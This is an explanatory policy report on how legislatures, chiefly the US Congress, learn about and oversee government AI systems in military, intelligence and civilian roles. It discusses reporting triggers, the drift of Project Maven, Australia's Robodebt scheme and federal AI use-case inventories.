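# How Legislatures Learn About and Oversee AI Systems in Critical Government and National Security Roles

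## Why legislatures struggle to see the AI their governments use

Legislative oversight is a legislature's supervision of how the executive uses its powers and money. Legislators create agencies by law, fund them, and then try to find out what the agencies did. In the United States, congressional committees do most of this oversight. In parliamentary systems such as Canada's and Australia's, ministers also answer to the chamber in person. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in intelligence analysis, military targeting, and decisions about prisoners and benefits, but the legislators who fund these systems often learn of them late, from the press, or not at all.

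### The powers of oversight

A legislature's strongest power is lawmaking, because a statute can authorize a system, attach conditions to its use or forbid it. Control of money is nearly as strong, because an agency generally cannot spend what the legislature has not approved. Committees can also hold public or closed hearings and request documents, and in the US Congress they can issue a subpoena if a request fails. Public auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), are independent of the executive and examine its records on the legislature's behalf. Inspectors general do similar work from inside an agency and report both to its head and to the legislature.

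Parliaments have begun to use these powers on AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running record that covered 68 countries by May 2026, includes an Australian inquiry into how public bodies use AI. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit opened the inquiry in September 2024 and reported five months later that departments were adopting AI inconsistently and were not open enough about decisions involving algorithms. A Canadian committee questioned the minister for AI in February 2026. In Argentina, members of Congress have proposed a resolution asking the security ministry to describe a new unit for AI in security, including the tools it uses. In the United States, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in May 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

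Legislatures need information to oversee AI, and the executive holds nearly all of it. Members cannot forbid a use they have never heard of. They have to describe documents in order to demand them, and an auditor needs some list of systems before choosing which to examine. Budget review also reveals less than it used to, because software, unlike a warship, may not need its own line in the budget. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google and other technology companies agreed with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to offer their AI tools to federal agencies at a discount. A discounted license can change how an agency works without a funding request large enough for a committee to notice.

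### What governments use AI for in late 2026

The Pentagon is the most visible case. Its GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025, offers commercial chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Michael put the number of personnel using commercial AI tools at 80,000 in December 2025 and 1.5 million the following June. By late September, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and people use them for much routine office work, such as planning documents, logistics and travel forms.

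Other systems are closer to the use of force. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for commanding forces and combining intelligence from many sources. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has also announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) with US Indo-Pacific Command. Its plan includes "initial targeting agents" within the first year.

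Rogelberg reports that civilian agencies disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70% more than the year before. One is a Federal Bureau of Prisons system, still in development, that would estimate how likely new inmates are to misbehave and assign them security levels.

The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary of the department's announcement, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their reports, websites, correspondence and job titles. In research and industry, a similar term, "artificial superintelligence", usually means a hypothetical AI more capable than people in general, but the renaming does not reflect such an advance. *What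 AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the official term more aspirational than accurate. The order does not change any statute, so laws that require agencies to report on "artificial intelligence" still cover systems that official papers now call "super intelligence".

The changes to the office's website probably matter more for oversight than its new name. The leadership page now lists two people. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that in late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. The deputy secretary of defense had already moved the office under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*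 (2025). The committees may well have the Maven director's name through private channels, but anyone relying on public sources, as most legislators and their staff do most of the time, does not.

### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks gave this problem its usual name, the "double black box." In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she argues that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and among the least open to the public, and that AI adds a second layer of obscurity to the existing secrecy.

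The outer box is secrecy. Classification keeps a program from the public, the press and most legislators, and leaves its supervision to a small group made up of members of a few committees, some judges, government lawyers and inspectors general. The inner box is the AI itself. Engineers train a modern AI model on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules by which it reaches its answers, and the result is an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. The model's decision-making can be opaque even to its creators, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Deeks. In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, Deeks adds that the officials who make national security decisions with AI cannot fully understand how those decisions come about.

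Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. Before AI, a senator with the right clearance could read a memo that explained its reasoning or question an analyst. Now the same senator may instead find a ranked list of targets and a confidence score. Secrecy also makes the models harder to examine, because many of the researchers who are best at probing them have no clearance, and few people with clearance know how to do it.

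In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that members of Congress will not necessarily know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, what part it played in collateral damage, or whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers, who are supposed to judge whether an operation is legal, will struggle to trace the data used to train the system behind it, especially when a contractor trained it. Deeks warns that contractors may also misstate how reliable their systems are, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. The executive branch itself would then lack the information a committee wants.

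It is debatable how much the opacity of the model itself, the inner box, matters. A committee rarely needs to know why a model produced a particular output. It can ask how often the system errs, how the testers measured that, who may overrule it and how often anyone has. Officials can answer these questions without explaining the model's internals, and human analysts are not transparent either. Government secrecy, the outer box, is largely a choice. Congress has required the executive branch to review for release the most significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on surveillance for intelligence purposes. Patel notes that the public learned from the redacted versions how some programs operated and whether agencies had followed the rules, so the government can probably disclose more about its AI than people commonly assume.

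Expertise and willingness to scrutinize AI are harder to create through legislation. Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate technical material if they had it. Deeks points to a bipartisan consensus that AI is key to winning a new cold war with China, which gives members little reason to look for problems.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Long before AI became an issue, political scientists debated whether Congress oversees the executive at all. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, committees hold hearings, commission studies and sample an agency's work to try to catch violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up rules, such as rights to information, to a hearing or to sue, that help citizens, interest groups and journalists find problems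 and complain. Members then respond to the complaints.

Members have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol takes up their time and may turn up only violations that none of their supporters care about. With alarms, other people do the searching, and members earn the gratitude of the constituents whose cases reach them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seemed to be neglecting oversight had largely chosen to rely on alarms.

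The model does not explain all oversight, since Congress also does a lot of routine oversight that no complaint prompted. Because many members share the responsibility, each has some reason to leave the work to a colleague, so patrols and alarms may both fall short. Officials also tend to know more about policy than the legislators who supervise them, and AI adds to this advantage. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) addressed the general problem. Some scholars assumed that officials would use their advantage to mislead legislators, in which case delegating a power would effectively mean giving it up.

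Secrecy does particular damage to fire-alarm oversight, which depends on complaints from people who can recognize a problem. In ordinary administration, a farmer who loses a subsidy gets a letter, knows which agency sent it, and can appeal or call a member of Congress. In national security, notice and remedies "are the exception rather than the rule", according to an essay on the website Brewminate, and people who do go to court also run into classification. Someone who learns of a decision may not learn that software shaped it. They will then complain about one official's judgment, when the fault may be in a model that has made the same mistake about thousands of other people. Employees who understand the system risk prosecution if they describe it outside approved channels. Many of the people whom military AI could hurt most are foreigners, whom no legislator represents.

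Lacking other sources, legislators rely on the press. In October 2026, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump to ask for a closed-door briefing on AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They cited public reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They also raised a US strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed 123 children, and a near-miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. They said that mistake could have started a war with China.

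Raskin and Garcia, the senior minority members of the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote that if the military had relied on a chatbot's faulty advice in the case of the school, Americans had a right to know. Despite their positions, they still had to ask whether AI had played a part. They set a date of November 11 for a briefing, but the minority cannot compel one on its own.

Alarms can work when people can see the system. Patel notes that Deeks's book describes two cases in which public pushback led agencies to change their plans. Suppliers might also raise an alarm, though Patel doubted in 2025 that AI companies would ever restrain the agencies, because the companies were pressing so hard for adoption. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complicates that view. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its technology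 for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled the government's actions illegal, as Vincent reported. A supplier can therefore object in public, but it risks losing government business. In this case, the public learned of the objection because a commercial negotiation broke down, and GenAI.mil went ahead with other companies' models.

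When legislatures can't rely on others to alert them to problems, they depend more on routine monitoring, which is also flawed. Its most routine form is the report that an agency must send by law. GAO found that the number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and the Pentagon now writes some of them with AI. According to Rogelberg, Michael said that AI can cut the staff time for a report from 200 hours to five. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-staffed team drafted a report on GenAI.mil and told him it was their best in five years, but he did not say which report it was. A committee can't tell from the text how much of a report a knowledgeable person checked, though the drafts may be good and faster drafting might mean fewer late reports. The executive branch's own monitoring is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles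 to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on a GAO audit, reports that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026.

### What a legislature has to settle

A legislature that wants to see more than this has to answer four questions, including which systems it should hear about. Notice of all 3,600 civilian uses would make the few that matter hard to find, so the duty to notify needs some test of significance, such as whether a critical public function depends on the system.

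It is also hard to decide when the executive should notify the legislature. Deeks proposes a statute modeled partly on the US rules for covert action, meaning activity abroad that hides the government's role. Such rules assume that a distinct event triggers the duty to report. Patel objects that an AI system that supports commanders in battle may run day and night, so Congress would have to define which decisions or incidents require a report.

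Notifying legislators without giving them the power to refuse can leave a few members with a secret that they may not discuss and cannot act on. Requiring their prior approval would give them a veto, and would also make them responsible for any resulting delay.

The department that runs an AI system also writes the account of it that the legislature receives. A committee that doubts the account needs someone who doesn't report to that department and who has the clearance to access the system and the skill to test it.

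## What makes an AI system significant enough to report

A notification duty is a legal duty on the executive to tell a legislature, or one of its committees, about a decision or event within a set time. It needs a trigger, meaning some fact that starts the clock. The systems a legislature most needs to hear about are the strategically significant ones: those on which a critical public function depends, so that their failure, misuse or withdrawal would harm government or national security. But dependence makes a poor trigger. It builds up gradually, and officials can disagree in good faith about whether it has arrived. A statute needs something easier to observe, and there are five main candidates:

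- Function: the public job the system does, such as finding military targets or deciding who receives a benefit.
- Legal effect: whether the system's output changes someone's rights, obligations or safety.
- Capability: what the underlying model can do, whatever anyone currently uses it for.
- Scale: how many people use the system, or how many decisions pass through it.
- Replaceability: how long the work would take to recover if someone switched the system off.

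### The triggers in existing rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by what they are used for. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) explains that an annex to the Act lists the uses that make a system "high-risk". They fall under biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices also counts as high-risk. A list is attractive because officials can check it before they build or buy anything.

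A listed system that does not profile people is still exempt from the high-risk category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exception for preparatory work could be large, since a lot of government software prepares a file that an official then signs. Bello y Villarino and colleagues encountered this problem with a system in New South Wales that picks out which wills a senior staff member should examine. One evaluator thought it influenced an official decision, and the other could not tell.

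The bigger gap for legislatures is that the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a police force uses a military system, the Act covers that use. It does not cover targeting or foreign intelligence, so its list of important functions, the best-known one, omits those that matter most for this report.

Current guidance for US civilian agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights and human safety, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). This test can cover a harmful system in an agency that nobody thought to list. The phrase "principal basis" is its weak point, because an agency whose staff review every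 output can describe the software as one input among several. The guidance also exempts national security systems, the US legal category of military and intelligence computer systems.

Laws on "frontier" AI, which place duties on the companies that build the most advanced models, define significance by capability. Because capability is hard to measure, they use the computing power that goes into training as a proxy. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. California also reserves its heavier duties for developers that take in more than $500 million a year. These thresholds leave little doubt about which models and developers are covered, but they describe only a company and its product. A legislature can't learn from them what its own government does with the model,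 which could be filling in travel forms or ranking targets.

None of these rules depends on how hard a system would be to replace. But under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms, regulators deciding which technology suppliers to supervise directly must consider how easily firms could replace them.

### Drift

A government can come to depend on a system through drift, meaning small steps that don't look like decisions a rule would catch. (Engineers use "model drift" to mean a model's declining reliability over time.) A unit tries a tool and likes it, and other units ask for accounts. The supplier adds features. Eventually the agency retires its older software, and the people who knew how to do the work by hand move to other jobs. The agency can then no longer do without the tool, though no official has signed a document saying so.

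Agencies sometimes acquire AI without seeking it. GAO describes how the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot the agency hadn't requested. A duty that applies when an agency "acquires an AI system" might not cover such a purchase, because the agency set out to buy something else.

Project Maven shows how far drift can go in military work. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created it on April 26, 2017, in a short memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Its first task was to help analysts get through drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, according to a Department of Defense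 article from that year. Work asked for monthly updates and sent copies of the memo to the Pentagon's inspector general and its legislative affairs office, but the memo provided for no report to Congress. Congress could still learn about Maven from newspapers, especially in 2018, when Google withdrew from the project after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

The Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, does much more than label video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that marks possible targets. In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell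 matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. In February 2024 US forces used Maven's algorithms to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

Maven then grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a May 2024 contract extended the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or specialty. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude later began powering Maven's language features.

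By early 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, and the United States was at war with Iran. A Pentagon official said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

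The five triggers would have fired at very different points in this history:

| Trigger | Date for Maven | What happened then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | April 26, 2017 | Work assigned AI to intelligence analysis for a military campaign |
| Legal effect | February 2024, or arguably never | Maven helped find targets for strikes, but people made the final choice |
| Capability | November 2024 at the earliest | Palantir announced a general-purpose model for classified networks |
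| Scale | May 2024, or January 2026 | Five commands got access; users reached about 50,000 |
| Replaceability | Some time between 2024 and March 2026 | Twenty people could do the work of 2,000; later, the Pentagon struggled to remove Claude |

A test based on function gives by far the earliest notice, but a notice sent in 2017 would have told a committee only about six people and some drone footage. The committee would probably have taken no further action. If the duty to report applied only once, at the start, nothing would have required the Pentagon to report again when the same project began to propose targets.

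The date when a system becomes capable enough to report is also uncertain, because a compute threshold depends on training figures that developers often keep to themselves. A committee might not know whether the version of Claude on the classified network was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Whether a system is large enough to report depends on where the legislature sets the threshold and on who counts the users. In May 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that the number of users had increased fourfold since the war began and that the total was "over 50 thousand" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 50,000 for January, before the war. The fourfold increase may refer to one region, or the officials may count users differently. A legislature that based a reporting duty on the number of users would have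 to define "user".

### Finding out what can be replaced

Replaceability is the trigger closest to what a legislature wants to know, but it is also the hardest to assign a date to. The Pentagon learned by accident part of what it would take to replace Claude. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. Later that month, during a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to get rid of the company's software. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the deadline moved from August 27 to September 2, and then later still under a memo stamped April 2.

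MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected little trouble because the department was already adopting other companies' models. But CSIS reports that he also admitted the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not simply turn on other models in classified systems. The evidence so far suggests that the department could replace Claude, but only with more than half a year of work.

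Claude is only one component of Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. The Army is building Maven into its officer training, and the Marine Corps has required units to file situation reports through an app within Maven. Nobody outside the Pentagon, and quite possibly nobody inside it, knows how well US forces would manage without the platform.

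Congress has an older signal that a system has become permanent. When the Pentagon makes a system a "program of record", it gets its own line in the defense budget. The imagery-analysis side of Maven reached that status in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the change for the Maven Smart System only on March 9, 2026. By then the military was already using it in a war. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded because it had "very little structure", and that it would not have grown as it did under the rules for a formal program.

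Probasco may well be right, and this makes drift awkward to regulate. The informality that helped engineers improve Maven quickly also delayed when Congress would see it as a separate item. Officials from the intelligence agency that ran part of Maven told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded the project without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. They found they could not hold suppliers to account for work the contracts had never specified, and a committee reading those contracts would have had the same trouble.

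### Robodebt and the word "AI"

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. The scheme used no machine learning. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every two-week period of the year.

Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. The averaging rule would treat them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. The government would conclude that it had overpaid them and ask for the money back unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

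Robodebt, one of the worst failures of automated government on record, would have met a function trigger from the start, because it decided who owed money to the benefits system. It would have met a legal-effect trigger when the first debt notice went out, and a scale trigger soon after. It would never have met a capability trigger. It would not have met a replaceability trigger either, because the government could stop averaging incomes whenever it chose, and eventually did.

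All five triggers fail if the statute applies only to "AI systems". The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not count software that follows rules written by people as AI. Bello y Villarino and colleagues measured how much this leaves out, using 163 automated systems that state bodies in New South Wales were using or developing in early 2024. They could classify 113 both by risk and by whether they were AI. Of the 49 that appeared to pose elevated risk, 29 were not AI under the EU definition.

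The exact share is uncertain because one researcher classified the systems from brief descriptions. A second researcher checked the risk ratings of 34 systems and agreed on only 18, though in most of the disagreements one of the two felt unable to decide. The gap itself looks real, because more than 20 of the systems were described in terms such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees". One of these, an Australian system, helps to set the security classification of prisoners. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing an AI system for much the same job. A prisoner might not notice any difference between the two, but a reporting duty limited to AI would cover the American system and miss the Australian one.

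Canada's directive on automated decisions avoids the problem by covering any automated system, whatever the technology, that a federal body uses to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. That seems the better model for decisions about individuals in areas such as benefits, prisons and taxes. The case for singling out AI is stronger in intelligence and military work, where a model's opacity and the speed at which it improves add risks that a fixed formula does not have.

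Robodebt also shows the limits of any reporting trigger. The government announced the expected savings in its 2015 budget, so Parliament knew a scheme of this kind existed. It did not know that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the law. A notice that left out that advice would have changed very little.

### The problem of too many reports

Broad triggers could overwhelm legislators with notices. Nearly half of the systems that Bello y Villarino and colleagues could classify in New South Wales, a single Australian state, appeared to pose elevated risk. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. If each agent counted as a system, a function trigger would produce thousands of notices about scheduling and paperwork, on top of the reports the Pentagon must already send Congress.

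Broad reporting duties also change how officials behave. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that public servants have a reason to avoid calling a system AI, since the label brings extra assessments and perhaps outside scrutiny. A legislature could receive many notices about trivial tools and few about the systems agencies would rather not discuss.

The usual response is to divide the reporting duty into tiers. New South Wales already does this within its executive. An agency must take an AI system to a review committee if it still poses high risk after all safeguards, and must run a pilot first if the remaining risk is mid-range. A legislature could tier its notices in a similar way. A system that qualified by function or legal effect would get one line on a yearly list. The agency would have to send a separate notice and give a briefing only if the system passed a threshold for scale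 or became hard to replace. The few hundred words a committee has time to read closely would then cover the systems most likely to need its attention.

Tiers alone do not solve drift, because a system can start in the lowest tier and officially stay there for years while its use expands. The duty to report must therefore apply again when use expands. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes forbidding certain uses of AI until Congress approves them. Under this plan, Congress could permit routine changes such as security fixes, forbid the move to riskier uses, and widen the permitted scale as it gained confidence. A duty only to notify could work similarly, requiring a new notice whenever the number of users doubles or the system takes on another function.

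Reporting each doubling of users would not have been much of a burden for Maven. According to CSIS, Palantir claims that the platform's user base doubled every six months for more than two years, which would have meant about two notices a year. The notices would have arrived while the system was still growing, when a committee could have asked what would happen if it failed.

The retirement of older systems may be the most useful event to report. Most drift has no clear date, but an official has to order the shutdown of the old software, and the agency loses its fallback that day. Agencies would still assign most systems to tiers themselves, as they do in New South Wales, and they would have a strong incentive to choose lower tiers. Thresholds that an outsider can check, such as the number of commands with access or the date the old system went offline, would make that harder.

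## Inventories, registers and mandated reports

Legislators learn about most civilian AI systems from lists that agencies compile themselves. In the United States, this list is the use-case inventory, a yearly record of the AI systems an agency uses and what it uses them for. Several other governments publish similar lists called registers. Agencies must also send legislatures regular written reports, and AI now drafts some of them.

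### How the US inventory works

President Trump first ordered agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Responsibility of Director*, directs the head of OMB, the White House budget office, to make each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned uses. Agencies must share their inventories with one another and publish them "to the extent practicable". The requirement lasts five years, so it will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

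The Act doesn't require anyone to send the inventories to Congress. It requires briefings for three named committees on contract safeguards and a set of pilot projects, but not on the inventories, so members of those committees read the public version.

For the latest round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community to file with OMB by December 22, 2025, and post a public version by January 28, 2026. An agency that used no AI had to post a notice saying so.

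For 20 common purposes, such as transcribing meetings, writing code and drafting documents, agencies need only confirm that they use AI. They file a separate entry for every other use, and for any use that is "high-impact" under OMB's "principal basis" test. This reasonably keeps the list readable, but it can make a very large deployment look trivial, because the deployment may take up only one line. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

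In a full entry, the agency describes the problem the system should solve, the benefits it expects and the outputs the system produces. It also states the stage of development, names the supplier, describes the training data and lists any demographic variables the model uses. For a high-impact system already in operation, the agency must also say whether it tested the system beforehand, assessed its likely effects, arranged an independent review and set up a way to appeal.

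Most of the answers about safeguards are multiple choice, so an agency can confirm that it tested a system without giving the results. The form has no field for a system's error rate, its cost, the number of people it affects or the older system it replaced. A legislator can therefore learn from the inventory what a system is for, but not how widely an agency uses it or how hard it would be to give up.

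An agency may leave an AI use out of its public inventory if freedom of information law would let it withhold the same facts. It is supposed to remove only the sensitive details, and OMB forbids withholding information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. The agency still files the withheld entry with OMB, so OMB has a fuller civilian list that a committee could request. Some agencies also keep fuller lists of their own. When GAO reviewed AI use at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, it examined an internal inventory as well as the public one.

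The same guidance lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a required safeguard for a particular system, but the officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. If the system is secret, the agency must still publish how many safeguards it has waived. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told a group of senators that waivers were a weak point in an earlier draft of the rules because agencies did not have to make them public.

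Patel's main complaint still stands. The Act exempts the Defense Department from the inventory and the intelligence community from all its provisions, and OMB exempts any AI that forms part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. The Defense Department's exemption covers all its AI, from a chatbot that fills in travel forms to software that helps find targets. Patel pointed out that agencies could even leave out programs they had already described in public, for instance in testimony to Congress.

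Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). In April, a Pentagon official said that staff had built 100,000 AI agents on the GenAI.mil platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The figures are compatible because a "use case" can be almost any size. GAO gives Maven as an example of one.

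### How complete the entries are

GAO's first check of the inventories, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had filled in every entry properly. The other 15 had made errors or left out required facts, such as whether a system was already in use, and two had listed software they later decided was not AI. GAO told all 15 to fix their inventories.

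Agencies have corrected some of this. They now use one standard form, and OMB has published their entries together since the 2024 round, which makes them much easier to compare. Homeland Security was one of the 15, and its 2023 inventory still had gaps when GAO looked again. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GAO had found the required information in the department's newest inventory, but that the entries reveal little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. GAO's web page still marks all 15 recommendations as open, but its notes on them date from 2024, so the page is an unreliable guide to how many agencies have since carried them out.

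The latest inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. News outlets disagree about how fast the total grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 1,757, which means the number more than doubled, while FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70%. FedScoop's figure fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 1,757 probably comes from an earlier version of the 2024 list, before late filers added their entries.

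Part of the growth came from a change in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects it had previously left out. Its extra entries make up more than a quarter of the government-wide increase from 2,133. Agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818 of the listed systems, about half, according to an April 2026 article from Global Government Forum.

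The high-impact entries matter most to a legislature, and they are less complete than the rest. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 of them, or 12% of the total. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A reader of the inventory cannot tell whether an agency failed to do a test or just left the question blank.

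Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. Brookings matched about 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see what changed when the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era risk labels. Of the riskier systems it could match, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

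Another 110 entries belong to types of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided that these uses were not. Some of those decisions are surely right. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether an AI system is the principal basis for a decision that also involves a person. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would make the list longer.

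Some AI systems are never listed in an inventory. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Meanwhile, its officials said publicly that they used AI to look for fraud in loan and pandemic relief programs. Senator Joni Ernst asked the agency about the contradiction in a 2024 letter, according to ExecutiveGov. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. Its inspector general still found in September that it needed to classify high-impact uses better, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

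Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025. Rogelberg, citing court documents, reports that DOGE used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity initiatives and canceled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and cooling system. This came out through a lawsuit, the kind of fire alarm that inventories should make less necessary.

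### Registers in other jurisdictions

New York State's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* statute requires the state's technology office to send its yearly inventory to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers, which the federal law does not require. The statute covers only systems that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights, so it excludes meeting software. It also excludes basic calculations and simple rule-based automation, so it would have missed Robodebt. Maryland's 2024 law has a narrower focus, requiring agencies to assess the impact of their AI and report publicly on high-risk systems, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*. A short list of high-risk systems is more useful to a busy legislator than a full inventory, provided that agencies label their systems honestly.

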